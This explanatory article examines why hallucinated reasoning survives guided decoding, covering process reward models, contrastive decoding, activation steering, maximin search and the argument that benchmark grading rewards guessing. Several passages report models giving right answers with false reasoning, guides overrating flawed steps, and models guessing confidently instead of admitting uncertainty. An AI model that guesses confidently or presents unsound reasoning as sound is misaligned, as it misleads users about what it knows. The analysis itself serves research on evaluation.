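# Hallucinated reasoning that persists under guided decoding

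## What guided decoding does, and what counts as hallucinated reasoning

Guided decoding is any method that uses an extra signal during generation to favour some of a language model's possible continuations over others, without retraining the model. Researchers use it mostly on questions in mathematics, logic and science, where it often raises the share of correct answers. Whether an answer is right or wrong, the explanation given with it can still contain hallucinated reasoning, which is a false premise, or a conclusion the premises do not support, presented as if it were sound.

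### How a language model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that flattens the distribution when it is high and sharpens it when it is low. Decoding is the procedure that picks a token from these probabilities. Greedy search always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The chosen token joins the text and the model computes a new distribution for the next position. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, which Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond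 Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, write as

$$P(w_{1:N} \mid W_0) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} P(w_t \mid w_{1:t-1}, W_0)$$

where $W_0$ is the prompt. Greedy search does not even find the most probable text. Suppose one opening token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation 0.3, while a rival opening has 0.4 and its best continuation 0.9. Greedy search takes the 0.6 and ends up with a pair of probability 0.18, when a pair of probability 0.36 was available. That gap is one reason to search more widely. A deeper limit is that probability measures how well a text fits what the model learned from its training data, and a false sentence can fit very well.

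A chain of thought is the series of steps a model writes before its final answer. The model generates these steps token by token, like any other text, so a wrong number becomes part of the context for every later token. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) point out in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* that programs that need to treat the steps separately usually split the text by simple rules, at the end of a sentence or at a blank line.

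### Three ways to guide the decoding

Wang and colleagues define guided decoding by the formula

$$P'(w_t \mid w_{<t}) \propto \mathcal{G}\big(P(w_t \mid w_{<t}),\, C\big)$$

$P$ is the model's own distribution over the next token, $C$ is the condition the text should meet, and $\mathcal{G}$ is the guidance function that adjusts the distribution to fit that condition. The adjusted distribution, rescaled to sum to one, is $P'$, and the decoder picks the next token from it. Suppose a model is about to write the product of 12 and 6, with probability 0.5 on "74", 0.3 on "72" and 0.2 on "76". The guidance function multiplies these by scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, which gives 0.10, 0.27 and 0.10. After rescaling, the probability of "72" has risen from 0.30 to 0.57. If the scores for "72" and "74" were swapped, the same calculation would raise the probability of the wrong answer, "74".

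In the survey's scheme, $\mathcal{G}$ comes from a classifier or from a heuristic such as a constraint or a lookahead search. Contrastive decoding has a category of its own there, and the editing of activations falls outside decoding altogether. The wider definition at the head of this section takes in all of these, since in each of them an added signal changes what the model writes while its weights stay fixed. (Some software uses the name "guided decoding" for forcing output into a format such as JSON, which is a different thing.)

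The most direct family scores candidate steps. The model proposes several possible next steps, a scorer rates them, and the search continues from the best. A scorer is the model or rule that rates candidate steps or solutions during guided decoding; many papers call it a verifier. GRACE, a decoder from 2023, belongs to this family. A process reward model, or PRM, is a scorer trained to rate each reasoning step rather than only the final answer. Lee and Hockenmaier note that it is usually a language model with a small extra output layer that predicts a number. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), for example, the decoder works with steps of 10 to 2,048 tokens and allows at most 50 of them. The training data for its scorers start from 10,828 questions with three solutions each. Every step before the first mistake gets the label 1, the first mistaken step gets 0, and training ignores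 everything after it. The procedure also samples 10 continuations from each partial solution, for a separate scorer that rates a step by how the solution continues. These ratings can differ from correctness, because a false step may still lead to the right answer quite often.

Other methods leave the steps alone and adjust the token probabilities. Contrastive decoding, the best-known case, chooses tokens by comparing the predictions of two models, or of two layers of one model. Wang and colleagues give the rule as

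$$P(w_t \mid w_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z^+ + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)\big)$$

with $z^+$ for the logits of the stronger model, $z^-$ for those of the weaker one and $\alpha$ for the strength of the correction. Say the stronger model gives token A a logit of 2.0 and token B a logit of 1.8, and the weaker model gives them 2.0 and 0.8. With $\alpha = 1$, A stays at 2.0 and B climbs to 2.8, so the decoder now prefers the token that the stronger model likes and the weaker one does not. DoLa, a method from 2023, applies the idea inside a single model by contrasting a late layer with an earlier one. The thought behind it is that factual knowledge sits in particular layers. Either way the signal is a difference between two sets of predictions. No part of the procedure consults a source or redoes a calculation.

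Activation steering intervenes even earlier, by changing the activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes between the prompt and the logits. These changes are made during generation to push the output in a chosen direction. The simplest version adds a fixed vector $v$, scaled by $\alpha$, to the activations $h$, so that $h' = h + \alpha v$. Inference-Time Intervention, one of the steering methods Wang and colleagues describe, aims to make a model more truthful by shifting activations along selected directions in a limited number of attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. The method does not involve rating the reasoning steps. It relies on the assumption that the direction represents truth and not something that usually accompanies it.

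### Right answers with wrong reasons

A shop has 12 boxes of 6 pens and gives away 10 pens. It has 62 left, because 12 × 6 = 72 and 72 − 10 = 62. Suppose a chain of thought instead runs "12 × 6 = 74, and 74 − 12 = 62". The product is two too high, but the chain then subtracts the 12 boxes instead of the 10 pens, so the two errors cancel and the final answer is right. A checker that only redid the arithmetic would catch the first error but miss the second, because 74 − 12 is 62 even though 12 is the wrong number to subtract.

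An answer can be right or wrong, and the reasoning behind it can be sound or unsound, which gives four cases. Liu, Lu and Wei named and counted these cases in *Survey on Hallucination in Reasoning Large Language Model*. They tested six reasoning models from 2024 and 2025 on 50 multiple-choice questions about classic books from the Chinese school curriculum and coded the 300 responses by hand. The table shows their names and totals for the four cases beside variants of the pens example.

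| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | "12 × 6 = 72, and 72 − 10 = 62." Absolute correctness: 160 responses | "12 × 6 = 74, and 74 − 12 = 62." Pseudo-correctness: 54 responses |
| **Wrong answer** | "12 × 6 = 72, and 72 − 10 = 62", followed by the final answer "26". Pseudo-error: 1 response | "12 × 6 = 74, and 74 − 10 = 64." Absolute error: 85 responses |

Accuracy is the top row's share of all responses, 214 of 300, or 71%. It would still be 71% if all 54 pseudo-correct responses had sound reasoning, or if none of the 214 did. Suppose a guided decoder corrected the answers in 30 of the 85 responses at the bottom right. Accuracy would rise to 81% whether the reasoning in those 30 was sound or flawed, but the share of right answers with flawed reasoning, originally 25%, would fall to 22% if it was sound and rise to 34% if it was flawed.

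A solution with a correct final answer but flawed reasoning is called a false-positive solution. How often these occur depends heavily on the task. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics look for the earliest wrong step in solutions by twelve open models of that time. Among solutions with a correct final answer, they found a wrong step in 3.5% for grade-school problems (the GSM8K set), 18.8% for the harder MATH set, and 32.2% and 51.8% for two sets of olympiad-level problems. The opposite case, a wrong final answer after correct steps, made up less than 1%. A correct answer to a hard problem is therefore rather weak evidence that the steps are sound, though a wrong answer is good evidence of a bad step.

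Chains can also fall in the top right cell without cancelling errors. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to the 2023 decoder of the same name, tests whether each step follows from a supplied text. Of the chains with at least one step that did not follow, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. In one example the model used memorised knowledge that happened to match the answer key, and in another it partly identified its mistake and changed its approach.

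A chain can contain a wrong step without its main argument being wrong, so the percentage of chains reported as flawed depends heavily on what a study counts as a flaw. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports on 24 chains that combined a correct answer with a reasoning error. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model repaired it. In seven it concerned a side claim, and in another seven it was a numerical or algebraic slip that could not change the conclusion. Only two chains had an error in the argument that supported the answer. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) found a similar pattern using a panel of models instead of human judges. On problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, the panel flagged an average of 0.99 defects per chain when one model's answer was correct, but rated only 0.17 as fatal. When the answer was wrong, the figures were 4.86 and 2.31. *When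 Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50 to 69% of the correct answers of three small models, where "flawed" means a score below 0.8 on the paper's own scale.

### True, valid, and faithful to the process

People tend to use "hallucination" for three different problems with a chain of thought. The chain may contain a false statement, its conclusion may not follow, or it may misrepresent how the model got its answer.

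Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish groundedness (whether a step is true according to the question and the supplied evidence) from validity (whether it follows from earlier steps without error). The pens chain fails on both, since its "12 pens given away" contradicts the question and its 74 does not follow from 12 and 6. Either failure can occur alone. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that correctly reduces $2x + 3 = 11$ to $2x = 8$ but then concludes that $x = 3$, which is an invalid inference from a true premise. A chain can also start from an invented fact and reason validly from it. Experiments in which researchers fix the answer in advance classify explanations by these same two properties.

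The distinction between unsupported premises and invalid inferences is workable but not sharp. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), two people independently labeled 48 reasoning chains. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.65 for unsupported premises and 0.73 for invalid inferences.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls a chain faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. It suggests testing this by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes with it. In the pens chain, one could overwrite 74 with 80 and let the model continue. If it now writes 68, it was using the written product. If it still writes 62, the written product had little to do with the answer. Faithfulness is separate from whether the argument is sound. A bad chain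 can pass the test because a model may really depend on its own mistake, and a flawless chain can fail it, for instance when the model has memorised the problem and would have given 62 whatever it wrote first.

Papers use "faithfulness" in different senses. Huang and colleagues use it for agreement with the user's input and with the rest of the text, so they count $x = 3$ as a faithfulness error regardless of what the model computed. *Catch Me If You Can* (2025) uses it for agreement with the model's underlying computation, and marks an explanation as hallucinated when it scores at least 4 for plausibility and at most 2 for faithfulness. By that rule, a true and valid explanation counts as a hallucination if the model reached its answer by another route, and the pens chain does not count if the model relied on it. The same paper describes its target as "highly convincing but fundamentally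 incorrect reasoning", but low faithfulness alone cannot establish that reasoning is incorrect. The definition of hallucinated reasoning given at the start avoids this confusion by using only truth and validity. A reader can check both from the text, the question and outside facts, while checking faithfulness to the computation requires an experiment on the model.

### Two kinds of confidence

"Confident" is ambiguous in a similar way. Stated confidence is how assertively the text is worded. *PRMBench* (2025), a test set for process reward models, includes a class of planted errors it calls confident hallucinations, which are statements that contradict established fact in an overly confident tone. Liu and colleagues noticed that models tended to write "possibly" or "perhaps" when they filled gaps in a book, but usually wrote flat assertions when they altered a plot that the book does contain.

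Model confidence is how much probability the model gives its own output. Lee and Hockenmaier list two common measures: the probability of the most likely token, and the entropy of the distribution, which grows as the probability spreads out. In the earlier example, the model put 0.5 on "74", 0.3 on "72" and 0.2 on "76". The entropy is 1.03, close to the 1.10 of an even three-way split, so the model is nearly undecided. It may still write "Clearly, 12 × 6 = 74". The model picks "clearly" like any other token, because it suits the sentence, and the reader of the finished text doesn't see the 0.5.

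Guided decoding makes model confidence harder to measure because there are two distributions, one with guidance and one without. The probability of "72" was 0.30 without guidance and 0.57 with it, and the increase came entirely from the scorer. A confidence figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which distribution it describes.

A polished explanation is no more reliable a sign of a correct answer than confident wording. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam. Adding a misleading passage to the questions lowered the share of correct answers from 62% to 49%, but the responses still included explanations and remained coherent.

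## Theory: why selecting better answers does not guarantee true explanations

### Guidance as reweighting

One formula describes most kinds of guided decoding. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives to a text $y$ in reply to question $x$, and let $s(x,y)$ be the guide's score for that text. The guided distribution is

$$p_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta s(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

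where $\beta$ is the strength of the guidance and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. At $\beta = 0$ the model writes as it would without a guide. As $\beta$ grows, the probability moves to the highest-scoring texts among those the model could have written anyway.

Contrastive decoding fits the formula exactly at each token, where $\beta$ is the correction strength $\alpha$ and $s$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the stronger model's probability to the weaker model's. A search that keeps the best of 16 candidates resembles a very large $\beta$ applied to a small sample. Step-by-step search fits less closely because the scorer has to rate unfinished solutions. Activation steering has no explicit score, but comparing the steered and unsteered probabilities afterwards shows which score would have had the same effect.

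The average score can only go up as the guidance gets stronger, because its rate of change is a variance:

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[s] = \mathrm{Var}_\beta(s) \ge 0$$

Sound reasoning has no such guarantee. Let $c(y)$ be 1 if the reasoning in $y$ is sound and 0 if it isn't. Then

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[c] = \mathrm{Cov}_\beta(c, s)$$

so stronger guidance produces more sound explanations only while soundness and score go together. The covariance has a subscript $\beta$ because it depends on what the guided model is currently writing. A score can therefore be a good stand-in for truth under weak guidance and a bad one under strong guidance.

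For example, in the pens problem (12 boxes of 6 pens, 10 given away), suppose the model writes the sound chain 30% of the time, the chain with two cancelling errors 20% of the time, and a chain that ends in the wrong answer, 64, 50% of the time. The scorer gives one point for the answer 62 and half a point for confident, polished wording, which only the chain with cancelling errors has.

| Strength $\beta$ | Average score | Right answer | Sound reasoning |
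|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 0.98 | 77% | 37% |
| 2 | 1.22 | 93% | 33% |
| 4 | 1.41 | over 99% | 17% |

Accuracy and average score rise from each row of the table to the next. Sound reasoning becomes more common at first, because weak guidance mostly removes wrong answers, and then less common once the half point for wording determines which of the two remaining chains is selected.

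Without that half point, the scorer would rate only the answer, and the two chains that reach 62 would have equal scores. The factor $e^{\beta s}$ would be the same for both, so their ratio would stay at three to two however strong the guidance became. A scorer that rates only answers therefore leaves the ratio of bad to good explanations for a given right answer unchanged.

### What a filter leaves behind

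Now suppose the scorer accepts or rejects each candidate step. Let $w$ be the share of candidates that are wrong, $f$ the rate at which wrong steps pass and $t$ the rate at which right steps pass. An overcredited step is a wrong step that a scorer rates as right, so $f$ is the rate of overcrediting. Of all candidates, a share $wf$ is wrong and passes, and a share $(1-w)t$ is right and passes. The share of wrong steps among those accepted is therefore

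$$\frac{wf}{wf + (1-w)t}$$

The values $w = 0.3$, $f = 0.2$ and $t = 0.95$ are illustrative, not measured from a real scorer. With these values, 300 of 1,000 candidate steps are wrong and 60 of those pass, while 665 of the 700 right ones pass. So 60 of the 725 accepted steps, or 8.3%, are wrong.

This is a large improvement on 30%, but a chain has many steps. If errors are independent, the chance that a ten-step chain contains at least one error is $1 - 0.917^{10}$, about 58%. Without the filter, it would be $1 - 0.7^{10}$, about 97%. For 90% of ten-step chains to be free of errors, with $w$ and $t$ unchanged, $f$ would have to fall from 20% to about 2.3%.

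The independence assumption is convenient but probably false, partly because errors cluster in hard problems. Suppose half the problems have $w = 0.05$ and the other half $w = 0.55$, which still averages 0.3. The same filter then leaves an error in about 10% of ten-step chains on the easy half and about 90% on the hard half. The overall figure drops from 58% to 50%, but anyone who uses the system on hard problems still faces the 90% rate.

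One error can also lead to others. Once a chain contains "12 × 6 = 74", the next step will often use the 74. A scorer that checks whether each step follows from the one before may accept every step after the mistake, since "74 − 10 = 64" is correct subtraction. If the scorer also gives the mistaken step too much credit, it may accept the whole argument.

The assumption also hides which errors survive. Suppose the 300 wrong candidates consist of 240 arithmetic slips, of which 5% pass, and 60 misreadings of the question, of which 80% pass. Twelve slips and 48 misreadings get through, so $f$ is still 0.2, but misreadings, which the scorer detects poorly, have gone from a fifth of the errors to four fifths. Running the same scorer again won't help if it gives each step the same rating every time. A different scorer helps only to the extent that it catches misreadings. And if a reader relies on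 the same cues as the scorer, such as tidy arithmetic, the reader will also have trouble noticing the surviving errors.

### Why ranking favours overrated steps

The filter above has a fixed pass mark. Most searches instead rank the candidates and keep the best, which adds another problem. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses this problem for searches that use a process reward model. It calls a partial solution, or prefix, viable if it can still reach the correct answer and non-viable if it cannot. It assumes that the score of a prefix is its true value plus a bounded bias plus random noise. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ and independent across prefixes.

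A search that keeps only the top-scoring prefix fails when some dead end outscores every viable prefix. To get a lower limit on the chance of this, Joo and Klabjan set a cutoff and consider the case in which all viable prefixes score below it and at least one dead end scores above it:

$$\Pr(\text{dead end chosen}) \ge \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{N^\star}\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Gamma + \lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{N^-}\right]$$

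$N^\star$ and $N^-$ are the numbers of viable prefixes and dead ends among the candidates. $\Gamma$ is the largest advantage that any viable prefix has over any dead end before noise, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. $\lambda$ fixes the cutoff. The inequality holds for every $\lambda$, so one can pick the value that gives the highest limit.

Suppose every viable prefix should score one point higher than every dead end, and the noise $\sigma$ is also one point. With 2 viable prefixes among 16 candidates, the search picks a dead end at least 30% of the time. Doubling the noise raises this minimum to 47%. With the original noise but 2 viable prefixes among 64 candidates, it is 56%, because 62 dead ends have more chances of a lucky score than 14. If 8 of the 64 are viable, the same proportion as 2 in 16, the minimum falls to 20%, so sampling more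 is not harmful in itself. The risk is high when a weak generator supplies few viable prefixes and many dead ends, which is when one would want a scorer to help.

More samples also raise the chance that at least one prefix is viable. If each continuation has a 30% chance of being viable, the chance that none is viable is 24% with four samples and less than 1% with sixteen. Joo and Klabjan's second theorem combines the two effects, and which effect is larger depends on the values involved.

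The paper's abstract says that dead ends become more likely to get spuriously high scores as reasoning gets deeper. The theorems support the slightly different claim that the accumulated risk of entering a dead end grows, because the search has to avoid one at every step and by definition cannot leave one. They assume that the noise never grows with depth, on the grounds that a scorer can judge a solution better when the final answer is near. If the risk is at least 5% at each step, at least 40% of searches have failed after ten steps and 79% after thirty.

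Keeping several prefixes makes failure less likely, because every one of them then has to be a dead end. In the example with 2 viable prefixes among 16 candidates, keeping four prefixes instead of one lowers the limit from 30% to about 7%. But that calculation holds only if the noise is independent across candidates. If ten of the dead ends are slight rewordings of the same mistake, a scorer that overrates one will probably overrate them all, and keeping four prefixes won't protect much better than keeping one.

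In this theory, "viable" refers to the final answer, so a chain whose errors cancel counts as viable throughout. Taken literally, the definition is very generous, because almost any partial solution could continue with "that was wrong" and start again. However, the one-step argument works for any division of the candidates into good and bad, so "viable" can be replaced with "sound so far" without changing the algebra. The top score still tends to go to an unsound prefix whose rating is too high by luck. The theory would then need a scorer whose ratings track soundness, apart from bias and noise. If the scorer instead tracks the chance of a right answer, its gap $\Gamma$ may be zero or negative, and better precision cannot fix that.

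### A remedy that spreads the search

Joo and Klabjan's remedy, maximin search, leaves the model and the scorer alone and changes which prefixes the search keeps. The name comes from maximising the score a selection would have in the worst plausible case. The procedure works as follows:

1. The model writes four continuations for each prefix it has kept, and the process reward model scores them. The score of a prefix is the average over its steps.
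2. The procedure measures how similar the prefixes are by comparing the scorer's internal representations of them. Similarity $K_{ij}$ runs from 0 for unrelated prefixes to 1 for identical ones.
3. It looks for the set of $m$ prefixes with the highest value of

$$\sum_{i} s_i - \tilde{B}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}}$$

   where both sums run over the chosen prefixes.

4. The model extends the chosen prefixes and the cycle repeats, for at most 30 steps.

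The square root comes from assuming that similar prefixes get similar scoring errors. Under that assumption, the second term is the most the scorer could have overrated the chosen set as a whole. The factor $\tilde{B}$ stands for the size of the scorer's errors. True scores aren't available during a search, so the procedure estimates $\tilde{B}$ from how much the scores vary within each solution. Checking every possible set would take too long, so a fast approximate method builds a set and then swaps prefixes in and out as long as the swaps improve the result.

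Suppose the search must keep two prefixes and $\tilde{B}$ is 0.5. Two near-copies with scores of 0.90 and 0.88 and a similarity of 0.9 together get $1.78 - 0.5\sqrt{3.8}$, about 0.81. Pairing the 0.90 prefix with a different approach that scores 0.70 and has a similarity of 0.1 to it gives $1.60 - 0.5\sqrt{2.2}$, about 0.86. Maximin search therefore keeps the two different approaches, while ordinary search would keep the near-copies.

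The experiments used two small generators, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini, and a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers with a budget of 64 parallel solutions. Best-of-N generates 64 complete solutions and picks the one with the highest score. Each AIME set has only 30 problems.

| Generator and method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
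|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, best-of-N | 88.4 | 76.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| Qwen, step-guided search | 87.5 | 76.6 | 15.6 | 17.8 |
| Qwen, maximin search | 89.3 | 78.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| Phi, best-of-N | 89.6 | 65.8 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Phi, step-guided search | 91.4 | 66.4 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Phi, maximin search | 91.2 | 70.2 | 8.9 | 7.8 |

Maximin search was best or tied for best in 14 of the 16 combinations of generator, test and budget (the other budget was 16). Joo and Klabjan report an average improvement of 17 to 35% over step-guided search, but their results don't match that range. Averaging the relative gains over the four tests gives between 3% and 28%, depending on generator and budget, and most of that comes from AIME. One AIME score nearly doubled, from 8.9% to 16.7%, but that is only about two more problems out of 30. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the average gain is 1.9 percentage points.

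A test with artificial noise bears more directly on the theory. Joo and Klabjan added random noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 to the scores on 100 problems from MATH-500. Step-guided search lost 12.7% of its accuracy, roughly nine problems, and maximin search lost 1.4%, roughly one. The exact losses are uncertain because the paper gives the starting accuracy of step-guided search as 76% in one place and 71% in another, but the difference between the methods is large. This difference supports the idea that spreading the search protects it against random scoring errors.

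All of these figures measure final answers. Keeping different approaches makes a sound one more likely to remain, but the penalty depends on similarity, not truth, so it also helps an unusual false step that has a high score.

### Grading that rewards guessing

The argument so far assumes that the model produces false steps. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) try to explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* where confident falsehoods come from and why later training doesn't remove them.

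Their account of the origin concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They compare writing valid text with recognising it. Imagine a test in which half the texts are valid and half are random errors, and let the model act as a classifier that accepts any text to which it gives more than a certain probability. Then

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

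Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's outputs that are errors, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate on the "is it valid?" test. $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid texts divided by the number of possible errors. $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to make it small. So a model that misclassifies 10% of the texts should have an error rate of at least 20% minus $|V|/|E|$ and $\delta$.

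Birthdays are the standard example, because no pattern predicts them and each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that the model gets at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no mistakes. Models can also err where a pattern exists but they represent it poorly. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". For these reasons, $w$ in the filter formula is above zero before any guide is applied.

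Kalai and colleagues argue that falsehoods persist because of how models are graded. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If the model's best guess has a probability $q$ of being right, guessing earns $q$ points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores better whenever $q$ is above zero, even if the model is guessing a birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. They imagine a Model A that always signals its uncertainty correctly and a Model B that is identical except that it guesses when unsure. Model B gets the higher score, so developers who select and train models by such scores will end up with something like Model B.

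OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for a general audience, illustrates this with two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. By accuracy alone, o4-mini scores slightly higher, despite making almost three times as many errors. The models differ in much more than their readiness to guess, so the comparison shows the flaw in the scoring but doesn't measure how much that flaw contributes to hallucination.

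The proposed solution is to penalise confident errors more than expressions of uncertainty, and to do this in the main benchmarks, because a few extra hallucination tests wouldn't outweigh the others. If a wrong answer loses $k$ points, the expected score from guessing is $q - k(1-q)$, so guessing is worthwhile only when $q$ exceeds $k/(1+k)$. That threshold is 50% confidence for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three.

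### Objections to the incentive argument

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the premise that a model guesses. It argues that a model only computes the next token and doesn't choose between answering and abstaining, so incentives can change the style of what it writes but not the fact that it always writes something. This describes the mechanism correctly but doesn't defeat the incentive argument, because "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and training can make it more or less probable. The abstention rates of 1% and 52% on SimpleQA are hard to dismiss as a matter of style. The incentive argument does require some internal signal that separates the questions a model can answer correctly from those it can't, or the model would abstain on the wrong ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points to evidence that larger models have such a signal, since they are reasonably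 well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

The same paper gives two explanations besides the incentive argument and treats all three as complementary. The first is based on a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable ground truth on every possible input. This seems to contradict OpenAI's claim that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, because if hallucination means any departure from the ground truth, abstaining presumably counts too. The second explanation is training on human preferences. Raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them, so this training could reward false statements even if every benchmark gave credit for admitting uncertainty. The incentive argument seems to leave this cause out, though both could easily operate together.

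*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises a more empirical objection: Kalai and colleagues name both inability and incentive as causes but don't separate them. The paper presents its own experiment as a complement to their theory, not a correction. The experiment compares questions about obscure works that exist with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but an honest reply looks different in each case, so a difference in behaviour can't come from ability alone.

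### From graded answers to guides

In one respect, the argument applies directly to a scorer trained on final answers. Suppose a solution needs a value that the model doesn't know. The model can write a guess, with a 30% chance of reaching the right final answer, or admit that it cannot determine the value. A scorer that estimates the chance of a right answer should give the guess 0.3 and the admission close to zero, so the search drops the admission. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also includes reward models among the things that penalise abstention, though its examples, such as GPQA and MATH, are benchmarks.

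The parallel is weaker in other respects. Training changes how often a model writes each kind of text, while guidance only selects from what the model already writes. If no candidate contains an admission of ignorance, the guide can't suppress one. Rewarding right answers also doesn't automatically favour assertive wording. "The product is probably 74" and "Clearly, the product is 74" should lead to the right final answer about equally often, so a scorer that estimated this chance perfectly would rate them about the same and leave their proportions roughly unchanged. A real scorer may still have learned to favour "clearly" if confidently worded solutions were more often right in its training data.

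The incentive argument applies least to right answers with false explanations. Kalai and colleagues explain why a model would risk a wrong answer, but a false-positive solution has no wrong answer to penalise. Their solution wouldn't help either. Even if a wrong answer lost three points, "12 × 6 = 74, and 74 − 12 = 62" would get full marks. This kind of hallucinated reasoning persists because the grading ignores the steps, which can happen even when guessing isn't rewarded.

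Scorers that learn from sampled continuations, such as one in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, can prefer a false step to a sound one. For example, seven out of ten continuations from a false step might reach the right answer, because the model repairs the mistake or has memorised the result, while only four out of ten succeed from a sound step on a harder route. The false step then scores 0.7 and the sound one 0.4, so the search keeps the false one. Sampling more continuations would not fix this, because it would only make the estimates of these success rates more precise.

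Training the scorer on whether each step is correct at least aims at the right target. Its success then depends on how low $f$ can go, which has to be measured by testing real scorers. Formal proof checkers bring $f$ close to zero for arguments written in a formal language, but a person or model still has to translate the question and the explanation into that language correctly.

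## Experiments on guided search: what improves and where it stops

Most experiments on guided search use step-level beam search, which scores partial solutions after every step, or a similar method. These experiments show clear gains in correct answers. Most of them checked only the answers, so it is harder to say whether the reasoning also improves.

### How the search works

The search has two settings: $K$, the number of candidates per round, and $b$, the number that survive.

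1. The model writes $K$ candidates for the first step.
2. The scorer rates every candidate.
3. The search keeps the $b$ best and deletes the others.
4. The model writes $K/b$ continuations of each survivor, which gives $K$ new candidates.
5. The cycle repeats from the second step until every survivor has a final answer or the search reaches a limit on length.

In the earlier pens problem (12 boxes of 6 pens, 10 given away), with $K = 4$ and $b = 2$, suppose the first candidates are "12 × 6 = 72" with a score of 0.9, "12 × 6 = 74" with 0.7, "12 + 6 = 18" with 0.3 and "6 × 10 = 60" with 0.2. The search keeps 72 and 74. If the best continuations are then "72 − 10 = 62" and "74 − 10 = 64", it returns one right answer and one wrong one. It kept the false product because the other two candidates scored even lower. The search also can't restore a candidate it has deleted. If 74 and 18 had scored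 highest, it would have deleted the correct product, and the model could have reached the right answer only by correcting itself later.

Maximin search, described above, changes only the third step of this procedure. Earlier systems differ mainly in where the scores come from.

### Learning from aligned mistakes

*GRACE*, the 2023 decoder, keeps a single path and uses a small trained scorer with about 340 million parameters. Its developers had correct reference solutions but no labels for individual steps, so they produced the labels automatically. For each task, they collected roughly 100,000 sampled solutions with wrong final answers, since each of these must contain a mistake. An alignment algorithm matched each solution's steps to the most similar steps in the reference, and a program compared the numbers after the equals signs. The first mismatch gave them a training pair of one correct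 and one incorrect step, both continuing the same correct beginning.

During decoding, the search picks the candidate step $s$ with the highest value of

$$(1-\beta)\log p(s \mid q, r) + \beta\, D(q, r, s)$$

where $q$ is the question, $r$ the solution so far, $p$ the model's own probability and $D$ the trained score. The developers trained $D$ to put the correct step of each pair above the incorrect one by a margin. When they trained it to label single steps as right or wrong instead, accuracy on a development set fell from 38.2% to 16.8%. The successful scorer has therefore learned to rank steps, and the highest-ranked of several wrong steps is still wrong.

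Guided search raised the GSM8K accuracy of FLAN-T5, a 778-million-parameter model, from 26.9% under greedy search to 34.3%. It raised LLaMA 7B's accuracy from 12.9% to 16.2% on GSM8K and from 54.0% to 84.9% on MultiArith, an easier set of word problems. An external calculator did the arithmetic in these tests, so the remaining errors were probably mostly wrong operations, wrong numbers and misreadings.

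The developers also checked the steps. First, they used GPT-3.5-turbo to rate, after each step, whether the solution so far was correct. The share of partial solutions rated correct rose from 46.5% to 53.5%, so nearly half were still rated as containing an error. Second, human annotators looked for major mistakes in solutions to 200 GSM8K questions that both methods had answered correctly. A major mistake was a false statement or a step that one would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The annotators found major mistakes in 9.0% of greedy search solutions and 5.0% of guided search solutions.

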